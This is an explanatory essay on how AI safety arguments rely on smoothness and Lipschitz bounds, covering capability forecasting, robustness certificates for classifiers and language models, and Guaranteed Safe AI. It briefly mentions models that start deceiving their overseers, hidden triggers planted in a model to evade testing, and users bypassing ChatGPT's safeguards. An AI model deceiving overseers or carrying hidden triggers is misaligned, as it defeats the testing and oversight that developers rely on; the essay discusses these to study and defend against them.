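# Smoothness assumptions in AI safety arguments, and what abrupt capability changes do to them

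## What it means to assume that AI changes smoothly

A smoothness assumption is the premise that a quantity changes by a limited amount when something it depends on changes a little. Engineers rely on such assumptions constantly. For example, if a bridge carries 20 tonnes with strength to spare, they expect it to carry 20.1. AI safety arguments rely on them more heavily, because nobody can test an AI system on every input it will meet, or test a model that does not yet exist. Developers therefore extrapolate from the tests they can run.

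People who assume smoothness in safety arguments nearly always reason that if a system was safe in the cases its developers checked, and there is a limit to how fast it changes, then it is also safe slightly beyond those cases.

Suppose a developer scores its models from 0 to 100 on how much they could help someone plan a cyberattack, and has decided that a score of 60 calls for stronger safeguards. The current model scores 40. In the past, the score has risen by at most 5 points each time the developer doubled the computing power used for training, so the developer concludes that reaching 60 will take at least four more doublings, or sixteen times the current computing power. But the next doubling unexpectedly raises the score by 25 points, to 65. The measurement of 40 was correct and the threshold of 60 may have been sensible, but the developer was wrong to assume that a doubling would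 add at most 5 points.

Let D(x) be the danger score after x doublings, T the threshold and L the largest possible rise per doubling. If the last tested model is at x₀ and D(x₀) is below T, the score stays below T for any further increase of less than (T − D(x₀)) / L doublings. The developer measures D(x₀) and chooses T, but L has to hold for every model within that margin, and most of those models do not exist yet.

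Control engineers use the same argument in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine or a medical treatment by trial while trying to avoid harmful settings. Researchers have used it or its variants for robot learning and automated deep brain stimulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The user supplies a few settings already known to be safe, a level below which the outcome (patient comfort, for instance) must not fall, and an upper limit on how fast the outcome can change from one setting to the next. The algorithm repeatedly tries a setting from the safe set, measures the outcome, and adds the neighbouring settings where the outcome would stay above the level even if it fell as fast as the limit allows. Without some restriction on how the outcome varies across settings, the method could not start, because a measurement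 at one setting would reveal nothing about the setting beside it.

### Why continuity is too weak

Continuity is the obvious candidate for that restriction. A function is continuous if we can make the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough, which means its graph has no gaps.

Assuming only that capability changes continuously is close to useless for a safety argument. Suppose a developer has tested models at 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power and found scores of 25, 30, 35 and 40. One continuous curve through those four points reaches 45 at 16 units. Another passes through the same points but rises to 90 before computing power has grown by a further one per cent. More tests do not help, because continuous curves of both kinds can be drawn through any finite set of points, and a spike can fall between two tests as easily as after the last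 one.

The argument needs a Lipschitz bound, which is a known number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, or |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for every pair of inputs x and y. The curve must then lie between two straight lines through any measured point, with slopes L and −L. This limit allows a test at one point to count as evidence about nearby points.

Continuity does not limit how steeply a score can rise, as an S-shaped curve shows. Let the score be 100 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c))), where x again counts doublings, c is the midpoint of the rise and k sets its steepness. The curve is continuous for every k, and its maximum slope is 25k points per doubling. With k = 0.2, the maximum slope is 5, and the score takes about 22 doublings to climb from 10 to 90. With k = 20, the maximum slope is 500, and the same climb takes about a fifth of a doubling.

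A developer who tests once per doubling would call that second curve a jump. A jump here means a large change in a capability for a small change in the variable it is plotted against, so it need not be a discontinuity in the mathematical sense. A break in slope is a milder change, in which the trend stays connected but starts to rise or fall at a different rate. If the rise in the worked example went from 5 points per doubling to 15, the next model would score 55 and the one after it 70. The margin would shrink from four doublings to one and a third, but a test after the first doubling would show a score ten points above the forecast and still under 60. The jump of 25 would take the score past 60 before any test showed a departure from the forecast.

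Some researchers consider continuity itself important. In the essay *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit argues that a discontinuous jump is fundamentally different from a very steep but continuous rise, because the steep rise still produces intermediate systems, such as models that have begun to deceive their overseers but are still bad at it. Overseers can learn from these models, and can slow or halt training when a critical measure starts to rise faster. One commenter objected that a system might go continuously from a preschooler's level to superintelligence in 24 hours, and that continuity would then help nobody. Kulveit replied that a developer with sufficiently fast oversight could still stop in time. That seems right, but the argument then depends less on continuity than on the rate of change. Intermediate systems help only if overseers examine them while they exist, so capabilities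 must change only modestly between one check and the next.

### Where the limit on the rate comes from

Few people who need a Lipschitz bound have one. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) states that SafeOpt's users typically do not know the bound, although safety depends on it, and that a worst-case value is usually so large that the safe set cannot expand. The same problem arises in the worked example, where a cautious developer who doubts the figure of 5 and assumes 20 has only one doubling left, and one who assumes 25 cannot complete even that.

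Estimating the limit from data faces a harder problem. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, considers a noisy simulation that an analyst can sample at only some of its possible inputs. The Lipschitz constant, the smallest valid L, is the steepest slope anywhere in the whole range, so the steepest slope among the samples can give a lower bound on it, with a stated confidence, but never an upper bound. Keslin proves that this lower estimate approaches the true value as samples accumulate. That helps somewhat in a simulation, where the analyst draws samples from the entire range, but a developer cannot sample next year's models. If the steepest gain so far is 5 points per doubling, this is evidence that L is at least 5, and it could be higher.

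People tend to use rules of thumb when they can't establish what a proof requires. SafeOpt's proof also requires valid limits on the error of its estimates, but Fiedler and colleagues found that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation used heuristics instead. These implementations often worked, but the proof's guarantee no longer applied to them.

Even a correct limit on the rate of change limits only how fast the danger score moves. Whether 60 remains the right threshold depends on the safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) describes this as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between the capability of AI and the capability to control it, both measured on one fixed scale. If AI capability grows faster than the capability to control it, the gap widens, however smooth both curves are. Control may still be adequate while the gap widens, if the gap started far on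 the safe side, and it can be inadequate even without any acceleration. Kulveit also concedes that "continuity does not imply safety".

### Terms from machine learning

The number of doublings is only one of several quantities in which people expect AI to change smoothly, and the others need some vocabulary.

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a useful system, partly by further training on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), earlier improvements came largely from bigger pretraining runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly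 from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, used to train a model. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably exceeded 10^26 operations. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing systems, usually by the percentage solved.

Loss measures prediction error. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of log 8, or about 2.08. If that probability were 1/4, the loss would be about 1.39. Pretraining loss, the value before post-training begins, is also called log-perplexity.

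A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, data or model size. The simplest is a power law, loss = a·C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b are fitted constants. If b is 0.05, each doubling of compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 per cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, cites 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues in which such relations held over six orders of magnitude. As long as such a law holds, each doubling changes the loss by less than the one before, which is better than any Lipschitz bound. But the law describes only loss, so a limit on the danger score needs separate evidence.

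Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it as the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements. If a new method reaches with 10^25 operations what the old one reached with 3 × 10^25, the effective compute is 3 × 10^25. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved roughly every eight months.

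One weakness of effective compute that bears directly on smoothness is that an improvement may be worth more at large scale than at small. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that saves a factor of two when training a model with 10^5 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a factor of ten at 10^15. To allow for this, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), such that the new method matches the old one's result at compute C while using only C / f(C). If f rises with C, the multiplier seems to grow from year to year merely because the models grow, and a trend plotted against effective compute can bend because the measure itself has changed.

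The other weakness is circularity. Computing effective compute requires choosing a measure of performance, usually loss. If loss is the measure, a plot of loss against effective compute falls on the old curve by construction, whatever the new method did. That plot is therefore no evidence of smoothness, though a plot of the danger score against effective compute could be.

### Smooth in which variable?

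Safety arguments assume smoothness in at least six variables, and evidence for one does not carry over to another.

- The system's input: a slightly altered image or sentence gets nearly the same response. For some systems mathematicians can prove this out to a stated distance, the certified radius.
- Training steps: the model after 10,100 updates behaves much as it did after 10,000.
- Scale, meaning compute, data or the number of parameters: a slightly larger model is a slightly more capable one.
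- Pretraining loss: two models that predict text about equally well have about the same abilities.
- Research effort: a little more work by researchers, human or automated, brings a little more progress.
- Calendar time: next month's systems resemble this month's.

The same history can be smooth along one of these axes and abrupt along another. Suppose the danger score rises by exactly 5 points per doubling of compute, and a developer that has been doubling its compute once a year opens a new data centre and trains its next model on 32 times as much. Those five doublings raise the score from 40 to 65 in a single release. This fits the compute trend exactly, but it is a jump over time because the score had been rising by only 5 points a year.

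An ability can also jump when plotted against one variable because something else changed. Post-training can add abilities without changing the pretraining loss, so the change is a vertical line on a plot against pretraining loss. Sometimes the missing variable is the wording of the request. Bengio and colleagues cite language models that abruptly got better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A commenter on Kulveit's essay gives a more drastic example, a system that begins to improve itself on a fixed supply of computing power. Its ability rises vertically when plotted against computing power, but may rise continuously, though perhaps explosively, when plotted against time.

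Kulveit distinguishes real time from "learning effort spent". The progress of DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks like a leap when measured against calendar time, but much less so when measured against learning effort. In its later safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind assumes that general capabilities scale fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but explicitly does not assume that they do so with calendar time.

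Another commenter on *Continuity Assumptions* reports the view of Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent sceptics of gradual progress, that after any upheaval someone will find a curve on which it looks smooth, but that nobody could have picked out that curve beforehand. Kulveit answers that some measure, usually one no one cares about, will also always show a jump, and that the dispute is over the dimensions that matter. Anyone arguing from smoothness therefore has to specify the variable, and the limit on its rate of change, before seeing the next data point.

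It also has to convert the margin into the units people act in, usually months. The four doublings in the worked example amount to sixteenfold growth. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, which would use up the margin in 21 months. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year. If the danger score follows effective compute, it grows ten- to thirtyfold a year, and the four doublings last between 10 and 14 months.

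## Robustness certificates for image classifiers and language models

Of the six variables, researchers have come closest to proving a limit on the rate of change for the system's input. They took up the problem because tiny changes to a picture can abruptly change the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. An attacker can usually alter a correctly classified photograph so that the classifier puts it in a wrong category, even though a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many defences held against the attacks known at the time and then fell to stronger ones, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is robust. A certificate is a mathematical proof that a system's output stays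 correct for every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried.

### From a finite number of tests to every input

Suppose a value depends on one number x between 0 and 1, must not exceed some limit, and has a proven Lipschitz bound L. An engineer tests it at points spaced d apart. No untested point is more than d/2 from a tested one, so the value there is at most Ld/2 higher than at the nearest tested point. If every test leaves a margin of at least Ld/2, the value respects the limit everywhere. With L = 2 and d = 0.1, the required margin is 0.1, and ten tests, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, cover every point from 0 to 1.

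A single jump invalidates the proof. If the value rises by 5 between x = 0.531 and x = 0.532, all ten tests still pass with the same margins, and their results do not show that the slope in that gap is 5,000 rather than 2.

The method also becomes impractical for larger inputs, because each additional input number multiplies the number of tests by ten. An input of two numbers needs 100 tests, and an input of ten numbers needs ten billion. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it would need 10^3072 tests. The margin would also have to grow from 0.1 to about 5.5, because the corner of a grid cell is far from its centre in so many dimensions.

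Researchers therefore certify one input at a time. A classifier computes a score for each category and picks the highest. The pick itself cannot be Lipschitz, since it switches abruptly at the boundary between two categories, but the scores can be. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the rule: if the scores have Lipschitz constant L, the pick cannot change within a radius of

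(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L).

Scores of 5 and 3 with L = 1 give a radius of 1.41. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, each of which runs from 0 to 1. Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one value from 0 to 1, or a thousand values by about 0.03 each.

All this depends on knowing L. A neural network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid but usually very loose bound on L for the whole network. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, even if no real input is stretched by the maximum amount at every layer. Engineers avoid this by building each layer from matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so every constant is 1 and so is their product. Most networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters until Hu, Hu and Fredrikson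 (2026) trained versions with one and two billion in *LipNeXt*.

As Brau and colleagues point out, the certificate proves that the classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate proves that it gives the same wrong answer for every similar picture. Researchers can report certified accuracy on test pictures because they know the right answers, but those answers aren't available when the classifier is in use.

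### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without any knowledge of the network's own L. It wraps an existing classifier, the base classifier, in a procedure with four steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
2. Run the base classifier on all the copies.
3. Answer with the category that comes up most often.
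4. From the counts, compute a lower bound pA on the probability of that category and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other, and certify the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

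The proof works because moving the picture a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the base classifiers that give the winning category 99 per cent of the votes, the one that would lose the most votes after such a move has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. In this worst case, the winner's share after a move of length δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ). In the example, it falls to 91 per cent after a move of 0.5, 63 per cent after a move of 1, and 50 per cent after a move of 1.16, at which point another category could win. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

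The averaging creates the smoothness, so the base classifier can jump anywhere. If p is the share of votes for a category, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ for any base classifier. For σ = 0.5 the bound is 2, as in the grid example, but here it follows from the noise, so the engineer doesn't have to obtain it separately. The winner's lead over a tie is 2.33 on this scale, and dividing it by 2 gives 1.16 again.

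Adding more noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy, because it also hides what is in the picture. Networks with a built-in bound lose accuracy as well. The table gives results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Method | Radius | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
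| | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Built-in bound, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1, the smoothed classifier from 2019 still certifies more images than the two-billion-parameter network from 2026, but the newer network needs only one pass per image and its guarantee is certain. To certify one ImageNet image, Cohen and colleagues ran their classifier on 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that the stated radius was wrong. Because they draw the noise themselves, that figure does not depend on future images resembling past ones, unlike a bound from a sample of test questions. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the method can certify a radius of only about four times the standard deviation of the noise. Answering without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

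Certificates also give less protection per value as the number of dimensions grows. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and tiny changes to all of them add up to a large distance. Against an attacker who can change every value, the radius of 1.16 protects only up to 0.003 per value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Choosing a different noise distribution does not help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved for a broad class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable change per value shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. Cohen and colleagues had argued that σ can rise with d because a picture at higher resolution stays recognisable under stronger noise. That offsets some of the loss when the extra values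 only add resolution.

### Transformers have no small Lipschitz bound

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose central operation is self-attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and self-attention replaces each list with a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that match it better. To score a match, the model takes the dot product of the two lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no Lipschitz bound if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

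The simplest case shows why. It has three tokens, each a single number, at −s, 0 and s. The token at 0 matches all three equally, so its output is their average, 0. If it moves slightly towards s, the attention weights shift towards the token at s, and they shift faster the further apart the outer tokens are. With all the model's parameters set to 1, the output changes as fast as the input when s = 1, 67 times as fast when s = 10, and 6,667 times as fast when s = 100. This ratio grows without limit as s increases, so no single L works for every s.

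However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs are not arbitrarily large, and concludes that the restriction to bounded inputs is not a significant limitation in practice. This restriction ensures that L has some bound. But *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the bound grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the text, and a certificate is useful only if L is small.

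Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the Lipschitz bound L small. They modified attention, removed the components that have no such bound, and capped the weights after every training step. Their largest model had 145 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With L held to 10, it correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model of that size. They matched the ordinary model only by loosening the caps until the proven bound reached 10^264.

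The true sensitivity of that last model is probably far below the proven bound of 10^264. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it operates nowhere near the worst case. But a certificate can use only the proven bound, and dividing any realistic lead in the scores by 10^264 gives a radius of practically zero.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) has since gone further in theory, presenting a design with L = 1 for changes to the token under consideration while the rest of the text stays fixed, however long the text is. For changes to the rest of the text, it shows only that the constant is finite. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition. Hu and colleagues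 left attention out of their network because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

### What counts as a small change to a text

Smoothing is the more promising route for language because it doesn't require a bound on the base model. It still requires a definition of a small change, and text has no natural one. Removing the word "not" from "do not delete the files" is about the smallest edit possible, and it reverses the instruction. Researchers therefore have to choose a set of edits by hand, and each certificate covers only those edits.

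Some certificates for language models cover synonym substitutions. Earlier methods certified a model's answer by deleting words from the prompt at random and taking a vote among the results, which gave loose bounds and required many samples. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups the altered prompts by meaning and discards outliers before the vote, which yields larger certified regions with less computation. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. It corrects a systematic shift that these changes cause inside the model, so more examples qualify for a certificate, but the method does not yet extend to long answers. A guarantee about random changes suits ordinary users, who phrase things in many ways, but is much weaker against an attacker who searches for the rare phrasings that make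 the model fail.

A guarantee can also cover the training data instead of the prompt. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first certificates for generated text, including an agent's calls to software tools, against an attacker who tampers with training examples. For models that take images as well as text, certificates mostly cover the component that reads the image. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), current guarantees largely do not cover how the model writes answers and follows instructions.

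Each of these certificates holds for one fixed model and one kind of change. A proof that synonyms cannot alter an answer does not cover a translation into another language or a long role-play that leads up to the same request. The developer also has to compute the certificate again after further training. Newhouse and colleagues distinguish a second type of Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output changes when the model's weights change. That bound could cover a light edit, such as rounding the weights to save memory. It cannot apply to a successor with more parameters or a different design, because it compares two settings of the same set of weights. In the worked example of the cyberattack score, a perfect certificate for the model that scores 40 would provide no information about the next one, which scores 65.

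### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a certificate for every possible prompt would cover only what the model writes, and people also care about the effects of that output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending proof to those effects. In its design, a world model describes mathematically what an AI system's outputs lead to, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

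Their case rests on the weakness of testing. OpenAI's testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also deliberately create a jump between grid points by planting a hidden trigger in a model, which no test would find unless the tester already knew the trigger.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none at all, through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. The applications they describe include translating code with a proof that the new program does the same as the old one and the far more ambitious goal of household robots that provably harm no one.

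Critics concentrate on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used such proofs on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proofs showed that the program would not fail through its own bugs, but they showed nothing about the landing itself. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still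 has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the DNA example is aimed at a claim nobody needs to make, since Dalrymple and colleagues also propose DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make listed pathogens. That is much easier to prove because it requires checking the sequence, not modelling the body. But it protects only against pathogens on the list, and a capable AI system might design one that isn't, so a more valuable proof would have to cover unlisted pathogens too.

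The fuller defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, concedes that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation rather than exact. This means that it allows for everything the world might do, and perhaps more. For example, a model that only places a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature, and may be enough to prove that a machine will not overheat. Guarantees can also be probabilistic, since the verifier can prove that the chance of a failure is at most 1 per cent.

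This answers the charge that the programme needs a perfect simulation, but the difficulty remains because the overapproximation has the same role as L in the grid. If it is too generous, the verifier can approve nothing useful, just as a worst-case L stops SafeOpt from expanding its safe set. If it is too tight, the proof succeeds but its conclusion may be false. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the second danger. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001, that bound is 90 per cent after 100 steps but only 37 per cent after 1,000. Somebody has to estimate ε, because no proof provides it.

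They reply to Hatfield-Dodds that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where others can check them. Stated assumptions are easier to criticise than unstated ones, which is an advantage, but stating them doesn't make them more likely to be true.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes handling errors in the model with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with the world and switches control to a simpler, more cautious system when they diverge. The verifier then has to prove only that the cautious system could still recover over the next few steps, which is far easier than proving that the system will stay safe for years. This works well for a vehicle that can brake, but less well when the first visible divergence is already the harm, as with the release of a virus.

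## Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

A certificate covers one finished model, so a developer predicting what the next, larger model will do has to rely on smoothness in scale. The usual method is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to a model that is too expensive to train twice. The best-known success of this method is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, its 2023 language model.

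### What OpenAI forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of two quantities, the loss and the success rate on a set of programming problems. For the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

which is a power law in training compute C, with b negative, plus a constant. That constant, c, is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer spends, because no model can predict text perfectly. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that it had trained by the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began and used none of the run's partial results. The final loss, which OpenAI measured on its own program code after keeping that code out of the training data, matched the prediction closely. The forecast therefore reached across more than 13 doublings of compute,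 whereas the developer in the worked example of the cyberattack score needed the trend to hold for only four.

The programming problems came from HumanEval, a benchmark that asks a model to write short functions in the language Python. Here the small models had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information from before it began. The fitted relation was

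−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI had thus chosen a score that is built like a loss, with the pass rate in place of the probability of a token.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which OpenAI plotted. It was almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

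The choice of problems limits what we can conclude from this success. Because very low pass rates are hard to estimate, OpenAI fitted the curve only to problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This excludes every problem that the small models could not solve at all, where a jump is most likely. OpenAI hypothesized that the same relation holds for those problems but did not test this. The forecast is therefore good evidence that skills small models already have to some degree improve smoothly with compute, but weak evidence about when a missing skill will appear.

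OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task, Hindsight Neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse at. It asks whether somebody was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 5 per cent chance of winning £10 and a 95 per cent chance of losing £100 loses £94.50 on average, so taking it was a mistake even if the bettor happened to win. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt first gives solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then asks about a bet whose result went against the odds. A model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their results gets this one wrong. On such tasks the wrong answer can be the more probable continuation of the text, so larger and more confident models choose it more consistently.

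Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect had been falling as models grew, and the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do even worse, but its accuracy rose. That surprise was welcome, but a developer who saw scores on a dangerous-capability test fall from one model to the next could make the same mistake by expecting them to keep falling. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remain hard to predict, and planned to register forecasts for more of them before future large training runs.

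### Why loss is easier to predict than a score

The loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, and each token contributes a quantity that can change by any small amount. Most benchmarks instead count right and wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, worked out where predictability gets lost between the two. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the calculation of the score step by step:

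1. The model gives the correct answer a log-probability, which is the quantity that the loss averages.
2. Exponentiating turns this into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share.
4. The model scores 1 if that share is the largest and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if each wrong option gets 0.2, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options, which a scaling law for loss does not provide.

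On a benchmark of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. After the division by all the options in step 3, that was true of only about 40 per cent, and scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the share further. Averaging over many questions does not fix this. Shifts of probability between two wrong options do not cancel out, because they matter only if one of those options is close to overtaking the correct answer.

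Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities. It hardly helped, even though some researchers attribute apparent jumps in ability to all-or-nothing scoring, because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A forecaster could try to fit a separate trend to every wrong option of every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, but the probabilities of the wrong options vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

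### How many tasks follow a clean law

Researchers use the term downstream tasks for the things people test a model on after pretraining, as opposed to predicting text. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tested forecasts of both loss and downstream scores on 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. From experiments that used one three-hundredth of the compute, they predicted the loss of a larger model to within 0.7 per cent. For downstream tasks they first predicted the loss and then converted it into an error rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong, with a second fitted formula:

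error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

With one twentieth of the final compute, this method predicted the largest model's average error rate over 17 tasks. The prediction was off by 0.05 to 2.9 per cent of the true value, depending on the training data. Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, the predicted error rate was off by 26 per cent of the true value with one set of training data and by about 80 per cent with the other two.

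Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, which helps a company that wants a generally better model. But a developer worried about cyberattacks needs to predict the score on that task. The prediction of the average was also less robust than it looks. Gadre and colleagues had selected the 17 tasks from 46 because a small model already scored at least ten points above chance on them. When they left the most expensive model out of the fit, the error for the best case rose from 0.05 to 10.6 per cent.

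In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, scattered too widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly. The models were small, and some of the tasks were probably too hard for them, so the predictable share might be higher among today's models. But forecasters always work from models smaller than the one they are trying to predict, so some tasks will always be too hard for the models they have.

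Details of the experiment also changed the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared these results with those of another group that had used ten of the same tasks. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, apparently because of differences such as the number of answer options. The text used to measure the loss also matters. For a reading test called CoQA, one set of training data looked better than another when they measured the loss on web pages, but worse when they used program code.

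Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) report a more favourable result in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the published scores of 77 models from 21 families rather than training their own. Three underlying measures accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the most important, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 per cent by itself. The researchers then used the 47 weaker models to fit S-shaped curves that predict a model's score on a new task from these three measures, and checked the curves on the 30 stronger models.

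Earlier researchers had labelled four of the tasks emergent, meaning that larger models had an ability that smaller ones lacked, and the trend in the smaller models did not predict it. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves, and results from models only slightly better than chance were often enough to predict where performance would rise. The same method predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps, from models that were much weaker at it. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up.

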